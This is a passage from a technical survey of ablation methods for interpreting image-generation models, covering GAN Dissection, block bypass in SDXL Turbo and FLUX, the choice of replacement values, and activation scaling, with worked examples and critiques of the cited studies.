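In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues worked out much of this procedure on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which make a picture from a random vector in a single pass, without a prompt or denoising steps. They used Progressive GANs, each trained on one kind of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms. The units they studied were channels, each a small grid of numbers, mostly in a layer with 512 channels. The rest of the network receives only that layer's output, so a zeroed unit can't affect the picture through another path.

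GAN Dissection first looked for units that activate where an object appears. It enlarged each unit's activation map to the size of the image, applied a threshold, and compared the region above the threshold with the regions that a segmentation network gave labels such as "table" or "tree". One unit in a dining-room generator had an overlap score of 0.34 with tables, where 1 is a perfect match.

An overlap could be a mere correlation, so they next forced sets of units off and on. Off meant zero. On meant a constant, roughly the average activation at places where the object is present. With s(x) for the amount of the object in picture x, x_on for the picture with the units forced on and x_off for the one with them forced off, they defined the average causal effect as

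ACE = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

and divided by the object's usual frequency to put rare and common objects on one scale. Adding and subtracting E[s(x)], the amount in normal pictures, splits this into two parts:

ACE = (E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x)]) + (E[s(x)] − E[s(x_off)])

Suppose trees normally cover 20% of the pixels, 50% with the units forced on and 15% with them off. Before scaling, the ACE is 0.35, and 0.30 of it comes from forcing the units on. A set of units can therefore have a high ACE even though the generator makes nearly as many trees without it. Only the drop from turning the units off, here 0.05, shows whether the generator needs them.

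A layer of 512 units has about 4 × 10³⁵ subsets of 20, too many to try. Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1 that set how strongly to intervene on it, and adjusted all the weights by gradient descent to raise the average causal effect (ACE) while keeping the weights small. They kept the 20 units with the largest weights.

In a conference-room generator, switching off 20 units removed most of the pixels showing people, and different sets of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when nearly every training picture of the scene contains it. This explanation would fit the results, but they did not test it. They could have tested it, for example, by training a generator on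 bedroom pictures, half of them without windows.

In their best-controlled experiment, a person looked at the ten pictures that activated each unit most and picked 20 units associated with visible artefacts, which took about ten minutes. Switching those units off lowered the FID against real photographs from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units gave 43.17. Human raters preferred the altered picture to the original in 72.4% of comparisons when the artefact units were off, and in 49.9% when the random units were off. All the test pictures came from a sample chosen for high activation of the artefact units, so the gain on ordinary output would probably be smaller. Within that sample, the comparison with random units is strong evidence that these particular units contributed to the artefacts.

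### The transformer blocks of SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo is a U-Net that needs only one to four denoising steps. Text enters it through 11 transformer blocks, each a stack of self-attention, cross-attention and MLP layers with a residual connection around the stack. Surkov and colleagues bypassed one block at a time by zeroing its update, then compared the resulting images for five prompts by eye.

Two blocks stood out. Removing down.2.1, near the end of the descending half, changed the size and orientation of objects and the framing of the picture. Removing up.0.1, early in the ascending half, took away most of the colour and texture. Without up.0.0, the picture lost local detail but its composition stayed mostly intact. The effect of removing mid.0, at the bottom of the U-Net, was hard to describe.

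This is thin evidence that the blocks have different functions, because it rests on five prompts and no numerical measure. Users of the model already called down.2.1 the "composition" block and up.0.1 the "style" block, so the people comparing the pictures knew what to expect. The architecture may also partly explain the weak effect of bypassing mid.0. When the code bypasses mid.0, up.0.0 still receives the features from down.2.1 through both the main path and a skip connection, whereas ablating down.2.1 alters both routes.

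Further experiments in the same work partly support the labels. Surkov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the updates of each of four blocks. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, here 5,120 directions per block. Researchers can then strengthen or suppress one direction at a time. In up.0.1, strengthening and suppressing the same direction often had opposite effects, which general damage would be unlikely to produce. One direction turned part of a picture blue when suppressed and orange when strengthened, and another exchanged shadow for light.

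Their setting for "turning off" a direction goes well past removal, however. If S is the direction's original strength, they changed it to

S + βS, with β = −6

Setting β = −1 would have removed the direction. Setting β = −6 changes its strength from S to −5S, which reverses its sign and makes it five times as large. The blue could come from that reversed signal, and removing the direction might leave the picture much the same.

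Surkov and colleagues also counted which blocks' directions mattered for carrying a visual difference from one picture into another. Directions from up.0.1 came up most for changes of colour, material, background and style, which agrees with the ablation. Directions from down.2.1 rarely came up, which they call surprising given the block's strong effect in other tests. This may be because the two pictures shared a random seed and their prompts differed in one aspect, such as "pig" against "bunny". The pictures probably had much the same composition, so down.2.1 had little to transfer. The count also depends on how strongly each direction differs between the two runs, which is not the same as how much the picture changes when that direction is removed.

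SDXL Turbo normally runs without classifier-free guidance, so an ablation has only one pass to modify at each step. The full SDXL model uses guidance, which requires one pass with the prompt and one without. When Surkov and colleagues added a "tiger texture" direction to both passes, no tiger texture was visible, although half that strength had worked in the prompted pass alone. An ablation carried over from SDXL Turbo to SDXL could likewise lose much of its effect if it is applied to both passes.

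### Ranking the layers of FLUX

In *Stable Flow*, Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024) bypassed each of FLUX.1-dev's 57 layers (meaning whole blocks) one at a time. They wanted to edit pictures by copying attention features from one generation into another, and needed to know which layers to use. They had ChatGPT write 64 prompts, gave each prompt a seed, and generated a reference picture for each with 15 steps and a guidance scale of 3.5. Then they generated the 64 pictures again, once for each bypassed layer, for a total of 3,712 pictures including the references.

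For each layer ℓ they computed

vitality(ℓ) = 1 − (1/k) Σ d(M_full(s, p), M_−ℓ(s, p))

where k is 64, M_full and M_−ℓ are the pictures made with and without the layer from seed s and prompt p, and d is the DINO similarity of the two pictures, computed with the DINOv2 network. A layer counts as vital if its vitality is at least a threshold τ. Their vital set has ten layers, and any τ between the scores of the tenth and eleventh layers gives the same set. The threshold thus marks a place in a ranking. To give it a meaning of its own, one could compare it with the similarity of two normal pictures made from one prompt with different seeds.

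Avrahami and colleagues repeated the ranking with three other measures:

| Measure | Ten layers with the largest effect, largest first |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 1, 0, 2, 18, 53, 28, 54, 17, 56, 25 |
| DINOv1 | 1, 0, 2, 18, 53, 56, 54, 25, 28, 17 |
| CLIP | 2, 0, 1, 18, 53, 56, 54, 4, 17, 3 |
| LPIPS | 0, 1, 2, 18, 17, 56, 53, 54, 6, 4 |

Eight layers appear in every row, and the other two places depend on the measure. Sampling noise also affects the places near the threshold. The variance listed for layer 25 is 0.086, which with 64 pictures gives a standard error of √(0.086/64), or about 0.037. The listed values look more like standard deviations, though, which would make the standard error 0.011. Apart from the first few layers, the plotted similarities are about 0.8 or higher, so differences of a few hundredths can change the order.

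The vital layers are spread across the network, as Avrahami and colleagues conclude, but the eight stable ones form three groups: layers 0 to 2 at the start, layers 17 and 18 at the end of the double-stream blocks, and layers 53, 54 and 56 at the end of the network. Bypassing layer 18 gives the first single-stream block the output of layer 17 instead of the layer 18 output it was trained on, which could by itself do a lot of damage. This explanation can't be general, because Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has no change of block type and its vital layers were 0, 7, 8 and 9.

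Surkov and colleagues also found layer 18 influential when they ablated layers and patched activations in FLUX-schnell, a faster version of the model. They had chosen that layer because its activations are larger than other layers'. Removing a larger update changes the state more, whatever the update contains, so part of a layer's vitality may come from the size of its update. Adding norm-matched noise at each layer would show how large that part is.

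The editing experiment gives the ranking some independent support. Avrahami and colleagues generated an edited picture while replacing its image keys and values with those of the source picture, either in the vital layers, in an equal number of other layers, or in all of them:

| Layers receiving the source features | Similarity to the source | Similarity to the new prompt | Match between the change in text and in image |
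|---|---|---|---|
| Vital | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Equal number of non-vital | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| All | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The vital layers preserved the source far better than the non-vital ones and still allowed the edit. A comparison with many random sets of ten layers would have been stronger than one with a single non-vital set. Layer 2 ranks third by vitality but was not needed for editing, so a layer can be among the most damaging to remove and still contribute little to a particular use.

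### From a changed picture to a claim about function

Bypassing layer 0 of FLUX turns every picture into noise, and the vitality formula ranks it among the most important layers. This result shows that later layers can't work without layer 0, but not whether it handles composition, colour or only the conversion of the latent into a form the next layer can use. Researchers should therefore also measure image quality, and be slow to assign a function to a layer when quality collapses.

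Automatic evaluation is least reliable on distorted pictures. Bau and colleagues saw this with an older bedroom GAN, whose distorted output caused their segmentation network to label parts of indoor scenes as "sky", "ground" and "building". Excluding units associated with unrealistic pictures removed the false labels.

The opposite error is to conclude that a module does nothing because the picture stays the same. Later blocks read a changed state and may respond to it. With two blocks, the final state is h₀ + F₁(h₀) + F₂(h₁), where h₁ = h₀ + F₁(h₀). Bypassing block 1 gives h₀ + F₂(h₀), and the difference is

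F₁(h₀) + [F₂(h₁) − F₂(h₀)]

The term F₁(h₀) is what block 1 added, and the bracket is the change in block 2's response. Suppose the state is a single number for redness that starts at 0. Block 1 adds 3, and block 2 adds whatever is missing to reach 4. Normally the result is 3 + 1 = 4. Without block 1, block 2 adds 4 and the result is still 4. The ablation shows no effect, although block 1 normally supplies three quarters of the redness.

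To separate the two terms, the researcher can record block 2's update in the normal run and insert it while bypassing block 1. In the example, this gives 0 + 1 = 1, so the loss of 3 is block 1's own contribution. In a diffusion model, later denoising steps can also compensate for the bypass. Comparing the predicted velocity within a single step, before the sampler changes the latent, excludes their effect. Bypassing two blocks together can also reveal that each compensates for the loss of the other, but testing all 1,596 pairs of layers in FLUX with 64 pictures per pair would take 102,144 pictures.

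In the GAN experiments, Bau and colleagues directly observed later layers suppressing a change. They forced 20 "door" units on at one position in church scenes. A door appeared when the position lay on a building, in a style and size that suited the wall, but none appeared in the sky or on trees. They then traced the change through the later layers, where it grew to a peak at layer 12 and had a larger effect on the final feature layer near buildings than near trees or sky. Testing these units only in the sky would have wrongly suggested that they have nothing to do with doors. Because the trace followed inserted features, it shows that later layers can suppress a signal, but not whether they also replace a missing one. The bypass experiments on SDXL Turbo and FLUX compared final pictures without following the change through the layers.

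Surkov and colleagues ran into a related failure when they tried to delete an object by subtracting its features from the region it occupied. The object often moved to another part of the picture. The prompt still included the object, and the rest of the network could still generate it. A detector limited to the original region would have counted the deletion as successful.

Showing that a block is responsible for one property and not another takes at least two measures and two blocks. For SDXL Turbo, one could measure the change in layout from the outlines of the objects and the change in colour from colour histograms. If the labels "composition" for down.2.1 and "style" for up.0.1 are right, bypassing down.2.1 should change layout more than bypassing up.0.1 does, and bypassing up.0.1 should change colour more. The two measures don't need a common scale, because each comparison is between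 blocks on the same measure. If bypassing down.2.1 changed both layout and colour more, the simpler explanation would be that removing it does more damage overall.

A block's position can also affect how removing it changes the image. In FLUX, bypassing layer 18 changed the global structure and the subject's identity, while bypassing layer 56 changed texture and fine detail. Layer 56 is the last block, so no later block in the same step uses its output. The same disturbance might therefore stay local at layer 56 but spread through the whole image from layer 18. Adding equal amounts of random noise at both layers would test this. If the noise also altered structure at layer 18 and texture at layer 56, the contrast would be weak evidence of what either layer normally contributes.

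### Software

Much of this work needs only PyTorch's hooks, which can replace any module's output. Specialized libraries mainly save the effort of locating modules and storing activations. SDLens, which Surkov and colleagues wrote for their experiments, records and changes intermediate results in SDXL Turbo. NNsight is a general library for tracing and editing activations in language models and diffusion models. Patch Explorer lets users inspect and alter single cross-attention heads. TransformerLens, probably the best-known tool of this kind, is for language models.

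DreamReader, a toolkit by Prakash and colleagues, covers the text encoder, the U-Net, the latents and the decoder. The user lists prompts and module paths in a configuration file, and the toolkit runs the ablations and ranks the sites by effect. A separate workflow can skip modules. Each run stores the model version, the seeds and the full specification of the intervention, so paired runs are easier to repeat. The published case studies demonstrate steering and the transfer of activations between models, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL-Turbo. Users who want to ablate heads in an MMDiT should therefore test the ablation on a small example first.

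Researchers should also check whether a reported score describes one image or the whole run. In a sample results table from DreamReader, "a photo of Jack Sparrow" and "a photo of Simba" have the same LPIPS (0.6919) and FID (233.528) for one intervention. The toolkit apparently averaged the scores over the run and printed the average beside each picture, so a paired analysis would require recomputing LPIPS for each prompt.

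## Choosing what replaces the removed activation

After an ablation, the later layers still receive some value in place of the one removed. Most of the experiments described so far used zero. Zero is easy to code, but the later layers process it like any other value, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that the choice is arbitrary. If an activation normally stays near 5, the later layers have never received a zero there, and their response to it may have little to do with what the activation normally does.

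In the formula αa + (1 − α)r, full removal means α = 0, so everything depends on the replacement value r.

### The average and the deviation

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in language models, split an activation into two parts:

a(x) = μ + d(x)

Here μ is the average activation over a set of reference inputs, and d(x) is the deviation from that average for input x. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces a(x) with μ, so it removes only d(x).

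Suppose μ = 5, d(x) lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and a later unit fires whenever the activation is above 4. The activation ranges from 4.5 to 5.5, so the unit fires for every prompt. Zeroing the activation stops the unit, which may change the picture a great deal, while replacing it with 5 changes nothing. The zeroing result is real because the unit needs a value above 4, but d(x) never affects whether the unit fires. So zeroing doesn't show that the activation gives the unit information about the prompt.

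If the unit's threshold is 5.2 instead, and the deviations are spread evenly, the unit fires for 30% of prompts. Mean ablation then stops it from firing on any prompt, as zeroing does, so the unit does lose information about the input.

The replacements also differ in how far they move the activation. On average, the squared size of the change is

zero: ‖μ‖² + E‖d‖²
mean: E‖d‖²
value from an unrelated input: 2E‖d‖²

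In the example, these are about 25.08, 0.08 and 0.17. Zeroing the activation moves it about 17 times as far as replacing it with the mean does, almost entirely because zeroing removes the constant.

Diffusion transformers contain activations much like this. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, found that dimension 810 of the residual stream in Stable Diffusion 3 is extremely large in every image token. Its value stayed near 150 across 1,000 prompts but grew as the noise level fell. When they disrupted such activations in a single layer, the pictures kept their objects, colours and layout but lost texture and fine detail. The altered pictures beat the originals in 51% of comparisons on CLIP score but only 3% on HPSv2.1.

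The prompt hardly affects this dimension, so replacing its value with the mean for the same timestep should leave the picture almost unchanged. The lost detail therefore shows that the network needs the large value, which Gan and colleagues attribute to the timestep.

Layer normalisation may also explain part of the damage. In an invented example, a state has 1,500 ordinary numbers with a standard deviation of 2, plus one number equal to 150. The standard deviation of the whole state is about 4.4. Setting the large number to zero reduces it to about 2, so after normalisation all the other numbers are more than twice as large as before. Gan and colleagues also disrupted ordinary activations as a control, but those are too small to have this effect.

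### What each replacement tests

| Replacement | Question it answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Can the network work without any output from this module? | Later layers may never normally receive zero |
| Mean | Does the deviation from the average matter? | The average may be a value that never occurs |
| Value from another prompt (resampling) | Does it matter that the activation belongs to this input? | It brings in the other prompt's content |
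| Value from the empty prompt | Does the module's response to the prompt matter? | The latent still contains information from the prompt |
| Matched noise | Would any value with the usual average and spread do? | It breaks the relations between dimensions |
| Least harmful constant (optimal ablation) | How much harm remains with the best constant? | It requires an optimisation, and the answer depends on the loss |

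The mean can be as unusual a value for an activation as zero. If a neuron is at 0 for 90% of prompts and at 10 for the rest, its mean is 1, which it never takes. Mean ablation would then give later layers an unfamiliar value, while zeroing would set the neuron to its usual one.

Resampling avoids this problem because the replacement comes from a real run. But in an image generator, an activation recorded for "a green dog" may put something green or dog-like into the picture. The measured effect then combines the loss of d(x) with the insertion of another deviation, so the researcher should average over many donor prompts. For each picture, the replacements at all steps should come from the same donor run, since a new donor at every step would mix activations from unrelated pictures.

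A more controlled version uses a donor matched to the prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes this as counterfactual ablation, where each input has a neutral counterpart. For "a red cube on a blue sphere", the counterpart could be "a grey cube on a blue sphere" generated with the same seed. This tests whether the module's activation carries the difference between red and grey.

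In a model that uses classifier-free guidance, replacing an activation with its empty-prompt value takes almost no extra compute. At every step, the empty-prompt pass already computes the same module's activation for the same latent, so the code only has to copy it into the prompted pass. This removes the module's direct response to the text at that step. By the later steps, though, the latent itself may show a red cube, and the module can respond to that in either pass. Copying activations from a separate run with an empty prompt is a different experiment, because that run's activations reflect the different picture it generates.

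Noise replacement swaps the activation for random numbers with its usual mean and variance. If the code draws new noise at every step, the errors partly cancel over 28 steps, whereas a single fixed draw pushes the image the same way throughout. An older method adds noise to the text embeddings and uses the resulting activations as replacements. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* warns that this method, like zeroing, can push a model's activations well outside their usual range.

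Optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. Let L(r) be the average loss when the activation is fixed at r. The minimum of L(r) can't exceed L(0) or L(μ), because zero and the mean are among the constants searched. It also can't exceed the average loss under resampling from unrelated inputs, because that loss is an average of L(r) over the sampled values. Optimal ablation therefore gives the lowest estimate of a module's importance among these methods. In the example with a threshold of 4, any constant above 4 leaves the unit firing, so the estimate is zero. For a diffusion model, one suitable loss is the squared difference between the normal and altered velocities, minimised separately at each denoising step.

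### What to average over in a diffusion model

Activations in a language model depend on the text and the token's position. Activations in a diffusion model also depend on the timestep, the noisy latent and the guidance branch, so replacing an activation with a mean that doesn't account for all of these can itself damage the image.

If a mean replaces the removed activation, each timestep needs its own mean, recorded with the same sampler, number of steps and guidance scale as the test. Suppose a dimension rises steadily from 100 at the first step to 200 at the last, whatever the prompt. The mean over all steps is 150, which is 50 too high at the start and 50 too low at the end, so any harm would come from giving the network a value that belongs to another timestep. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that the timestep largely determines the size of massive activations and that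 the text has a negligible effect.

*Position.* A separate mean for each image position keeps whatever layout the reference pictures share, such as sky at the top. A mean over all positions removes that as well. For some dimensions the choice makes little difference: according to *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025), the massive dimension in Stable Diffusion 3.5 varies little from one image patch to another relative to its mean. Text and image tokens need separate means in any case. Among the text tokens, position 9 may hold a noun in one prompt and padding in another, so their average describes neither. (Template tokens are easier to average, since the same token appears in every prompt.)

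Storing a separate mean for every position also takes a lot of space. One FLUX head has 128 numbers at each of 4096 image positions, or 14.7 million over 28 steps. All 1,368 heads need about 20 billion numbers, roughly 40 GB at two bytes each. Averaging over positions reduces the total for all heads to 4.9 million numbers.

Under classifier-free guidance, replacing an activation with its mean gives different results depending on whether the two branches use separate means or a pooled one. Suppose an activation feeds straight into the prediction and averages 5.2 with the prompt and 5.0 without it. At a guidance scale of 7.5, separate means contribute 5.0 + 7.5 × (5.2 − 5.0) = 6.5 to the guided prediction. A pooled mean of 5.1 in both branches contributes only 5.1, because it removes the average difference that guidance would have amplified.

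The network has to predict the noise in one particular latent, so much of a module's deviation from its mean activation may be a response to that noise. Replacing the activation with a mean over prompts and seeds removes this response along with any response to the prompt, which could ruin the picture even if the module ignores the text. To isolate the prompt's contribution, the researcher can run several reference prompts on the current latent and use the module's average activation over them as the replacement. With 20 reference prompts and 28 steps, this takes 560 extra passes per picture.

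The reference prompts determine what the mean preserves. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* explains that mean ablation and resampling delete only what varies across the reference set. If every reference prompt describes a cube on a sphere in some pair of colours, the mean retains the cube and the sphere but removes the particular colours. If the prompts are unrelated, taking the mean also removes most of the objects.

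### Register tokens in DINO

*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) tests how much the replacement value can matter. DINO models turn images into features for tasks such as classification and do not generate images. Some versions have four register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image and collect information about the whole of it.

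Parodi and colleagues replaced the registers after every block in four ways. They used zeros, each layer's mean over 5,000 images, random noise with the same mean and variance, and registers shuffled between the images of a batch. The table gives classification accuracy and a segmentation score, both in per cent, for the smaller models:

| Registers | DINOv2, classification | DINOv2, segmentation | DINOv3, classification | DINOv3, segmentation |
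|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Zero | 48.4 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Mean | 67.0 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Matched noise | 67.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| Shuffled | 67.8 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 |

The three rows other than zeroing show that, for these tasks, DINOv3 works just as well with registers from the wrong picture. Zeroing alone would have suggested that the model relies heavily on what the registers hold about each picture. The pattern was the same for a third task, matching patches between pictures, and for models about four times as large. Computing the mean from 100 images instead of 5,000 changed classification accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

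A random control would not have revealed the error. When Parodi and colleagues zeroed four random image patches in DINOv3, accuracy fell by about half a point, compared with 36.6 points when they zeroed the registers. This shows that zeroing registers is unusually harmful, but not whether the harm comes from losing their content or from introducing an unfamiliar value.

The replacements changed DINOv2's internal features much more than DINOv3's. In DINOv2, the patch features had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.96 with the originals, a noticeable change, but performance held. In DINOv3, the similarity was 0.998 or higher, possibly because its registers vary little between pictures, as in the example with μ = 5.

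Parodi and colleagues also checked that mean replacement can reveal a real dependence. When they applied it to [CLS], the token that summarises the picture, classification accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. This is a weak check, because [CLS] is the classifier's direct input, so the classifier received the same input for every picture. They also found that zeroing [CLS] in a DINOv2 without registers lowers segmentation performance by 37.1 points. Using mean replacement there would show how much of that fall comes from the zeros.

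They list image generation among the tasks where their result may not hold. A generator runs the network many times and has to produce fine detail, so small errors that don't affect a classifier could accumulate and become visible.

### The case for zeroing

Park and colleagues, who wrote before the DINO study, defend zeroing as an "intentionally aggressive removal test". They wanted to know what happens to a model's mathematics when a group of heads is switched off completely. They add that a large drop shows only that the model depends on the heads under complete removal.

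Their practical reason is that a good mean was hard to construct, since their prompts varied in length, content and stage of reasoning. In a pilot with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they applied mean ablation to two sets of five heads, one linked to reasoning and one taken from the model before its reasoning training. Ablating either set reduced the score on a mathematics test from about 60 to about 50. In their main experiment, zeroing did distinguish the two kinds of head. The score on the same test fell from 66.2 to 59.0 when they zeroed the reasoning heads and to 53.0 when they zeroed the earlier model's heads.

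However, a method isn't more accurate just because it separates two groups. The groups may contribute equally, in which case mean ablation gave the right answer. Zeroing another group of heads, those linked to trivia questions, reduced the model's scores on all four benchmarks to exactly 0. This could mean that the heads are essential or that the zeros stopped later layers from working properly. Trying another replacement value would help to distinguish between these explanations.

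Engineers who delete heads for speed can replace each head's output with its average instead of zero, with almost no extra computation. If o is a head's output, μ its average and W the head's slice of the output matrix, replacing o with μ adds the constant μW, which they can store in the layer's bias. (In a diffusion model, the bias would need one value per timestep.) *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing was "too aggressive" for this kind of pruning and that the researchers had to keep more components when they used it.

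Zeroing is better justified when the network was trained with the same values zeroed. Esser and colleagues zeroed whole text-encoder outputs in some of their training runs, which supports zeroing a whole encoder output in those networks, but not zeroing one word's vector and leaving the rest.

Zeroing is also a quick way to screen many modules. If zeroing a head's output has no effect, replacing it with its mean usually won't either, so a researcher can zero every head in turn and test other replacement values only on the heads where zeroing had an effect. The screen can miss activations that are usually near zero or whose removal a later layer compensates for.

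### Do conclusions survive a change of replacement?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, repeated a set of ablations with means instead of zeros. They studied circuits, groups of components that seem to produce a particular behaviour, in five language models of up to four billion parameters and on six tasks. The means came from altered versions of each task's prompts, with a separate mean for each token position. One of their main findings was that removing the circuit for one task harms other tasks about as much.

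Li and Subramani compared the accuracy losses from zeroing and mean ablation. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the two losses had a correlation of 0.97 across 180 combinations of model, task and circuit. For circuits made of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they had found the circuit. The average losses were also close, which a high correlation doesn't guarantee. They subtracted the loss from removing random components and divided by normal accuracy. For one type of circuit made of heads and MLP blocks, the resulting average was 0.56 with zeros and 0.59 with means. The largest disagreement was in the neuron circuits of a Llama model, where the average was 0.49 with zeros and 0.36 with means.

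These results support zeroing for comparisons between large groups of components. They are less informative about zeroing a single head or token, where one value the network doesn't normally receive could cause the whole effect, as it did for the DINO registers.

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check, but on weights. Replacing weights with their overall mean had nearly the same effect on the model's next-word predictions as zeroing them, with a median difference of about 2%. With column means, the difference was about 55%. The small difference for the overall mean is expected because that mean is close to zero.

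Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of replacement values for the heads or blocks of an image generator. The nearest work is Wu and Summa's study of attention sinks in Stable Diffusion 3. They masked the most attended tokens and, separately, replaced those tokens' value vectors with zero, a mean or an interpolation, and they report that both methods led to consistent conclusions. In layer 12, the top token receives about 9.5% of the attention. Masking it raises the other tokens' weights by about 10%, while zeroing its value leaves those weights unchanged and removes its share of the output. Wu and Summa found little harm to prompt-following, and the objection to zeroing applies less to that result than it would to a finding of great harm.

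Avrahami and colleagues ranked the layers of FLUX by zeroing each layer's update, and found that zeroing some of them did great harm. Repeating the experiment with each layer's mean update for the same step and position would take 3,648 more images, plus the runs that supply the means. Layer 18 would be the most interesting case, because its activations are unusually large in FLUX-schnell. If replacing its update with the mean did almost no harm, the later layers would depend on a large constant from it and little else. If the harm remained, they would depend on something that varies with the prompt or the latent, and averaging over prompts on a fixed latent could then show which.

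## Scaling a module's contribution up or down

A researcher can multiply an activation by a factor α instead of replacing it with one of the values compared so far. Scaling changes the activation's strength but not its content. A factor close to 1, such as 0.9 or 1.2, also keeps the activation near its usual range, so later layers are less likely than after zeroing to react to an unfamiliar value.

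Running the same prompts and seeds with several factors gives a curve. In *TexTailor*, Li and colleagues multiplied FLUX's text states in five of its 57 blocks by factors from 0.7 to 2. They scored the pictures on T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of T2I-CompBench:

| Factor | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3161 | 0.2653 |
| 0.9 | 0.6891 | 0.4395 |
| 1 (normal) | 0.7322 | 0.4908 |
| 1.2 | 0.7776 | 0.5389 |
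| 1.5 | 0.7804 | 0.5482 |
| 1.8 | 0.7643 | 0.5226 |
| 2 | 0.7415 | 0.5093 |

An on-off test compares only the scaling factors 1 and 0, and here it would probably have shown only that FLUX depends on the text. The curve also shows that both scores fall when the text is made slightly weaker and rise when it is made slightly stronger, whereas general damage would lower them in both cases.

The colour score falls unevenly as the scaling factor drops below 1. It falls by 0.043 points between 1 and 0.9 and by another 0.373 between 0.9 and 0.7, more than four times as much per tenth. There may be a threshold between 0.9 and 0.7, which runs at 0.75, 0.8 and 0.85 could locate. It is also useful to keep the score of every prompt, because an average can hide sharp thresholds in single pictures. If one prompt loses its red cube at 0.85 and another at 0.75, the average declines gradually although each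 picture changes abruptly.

The curve flattens between scaling factors of 1.2 and 1.5, where all the colour scores lie within 0.004 of each other. Li and colleagues report two baselines for the same FLUX colour test, 0.7322 and 0.7365, which differ by about as much, so the data don't show that 1.5 is better than 1.2. At a factor of 2, most of the gain is gone.

At a factor of 0.7, the model may already be failing more generally. Its texture score fell from 0.6490 to 0.2707 and its position score from 0.2935 to 0.1100, so the low colour score is weak evidence of an effect specific to colour. Claims about what a module does should rest on results from factors at which image quality holds up.

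### Where the factor acts

The same factor means different things at different places in the network:

| What the code multiplies by α (α > 0) | Effect |
|---|---|
| A block's update | The block's new content counts α times as much |
| The state that enters a block and continues in the residual stream | The block reads the same input, but older content counts α times as much against new updates |
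| A copy of the state that only the layer normalisation receives | Almost none |
| A token's attention score | The token's weight changes, and the other tokens' weights change to compensate |
| A token's message after the softmax | Only that token's contribution changes |

The second and third rows follow from layer normalisation, which divides out a vector's length:

LN(αh) = LN(h)

If the scaled state stays in the residual stream, the block's output is αh + F(h), and the next block reads

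LN(αh + F(h)) = LN(h + F(h)/α)

For the next block, doubling the state is the same as halving the update. Later updates u₂, u₃ and so on are added to the same sum, α(h + u₁/α + u₂/α + …), so they shrink in the same proportion. Doubling the text state before block 12 therefore in effect halves every update the text tokens receive from block 12 onwards, within that denoising step. Later blocks then change the early text content less, which is a narrower effect than "strengthening the text" suggests.

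Scaling at several blocks compounds. If the state is multiplied by 1.5 at each of five blocks, content that entered before the first block ends up with 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 times its usual weight relative to updates added after the last. With a factor of 0.7, it ends up with 0.17 times its usual weight. If the multiplication in TexTailor works this way, a factor of 0.7 is a much larger change than it looks, which could explain the steep fall in the table. Factors on a state should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, since halving and doubling change the ratio of old to new content by the same factor in opposite directions.

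Multiplying a state by zero is a special case when the state then passes through layer normalisation, which adds a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 10⁻⁶ and a standard deviation of 2, a state multiplied by 0.01 still leaves the normalisation at 99.9% of its usual length, while a state multiplied by 0 leaves it as zero. Because the block's input barely changes until the multiplier is very close to zero, a result at zero can't be treated as the end of a gradual curve.

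In attention, we can also scale a token's contribution at two points, before or after the softmax. In the earlier example, an image token gave "red", "cube" and "sphere" weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the score of "red" by 1.5 before the softmax raises it from 2 to 3, and the weights become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so "cube" and "sphere" lose more than half of their influence. Multiplying the message from "red" (its weight times its value) by 1.5 after the softmax leaves the other two weights at 0.24 and 0.09. The weights then add up to 1.33 instead of 1, so the attention output vector can become longer than usual.

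Multiplying a token's score by 1.5 reduces the token's weight if the score is negative. For example, a score of −1 becomes −1.5. Adding ln γ to the score avoids this, because it multiplies the exponentiated score by γ whatever the score's sign.

In joint attention, scaling scores rather than messages also changes how much information image tokens exchange with each other. FLUX accepts up to 512 text tokens alongside 4096 image tokens. If all scores were equal, text would receive 11% of an image token's attention. Doubling the exponentiated scores of the text tokens raises this to 20% and lowers the image tokens' share from 89% to 80%. If the picture improves, the cause could be the stronger text contribution or the weaker mixing between image tokens. Doubling the text messages after the softmax leaves the image tokens' weights unchanged, so it isolates the effect of the text. The same method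 can scale messages from image tokens to text tokens up or down.

In FLUX, scaling the text vector after layer normalisation mostly changes the values. It hardly affects the attention weights, because FLUX normalises the queries and keys again before computing the attention scores.

FreeU (Si, Huang and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of scaling in diffusion models. It multiplies features on the main path of a U-Net's second half by a factor above 1 and weakens the low-frequency part of the features from skip connections. Shifting the balance between the two routes this way can improve images without training, which was FreeU's goal, but a better image alone doesn't show what either route normally contributes.

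### TexTailor's test of single blocks

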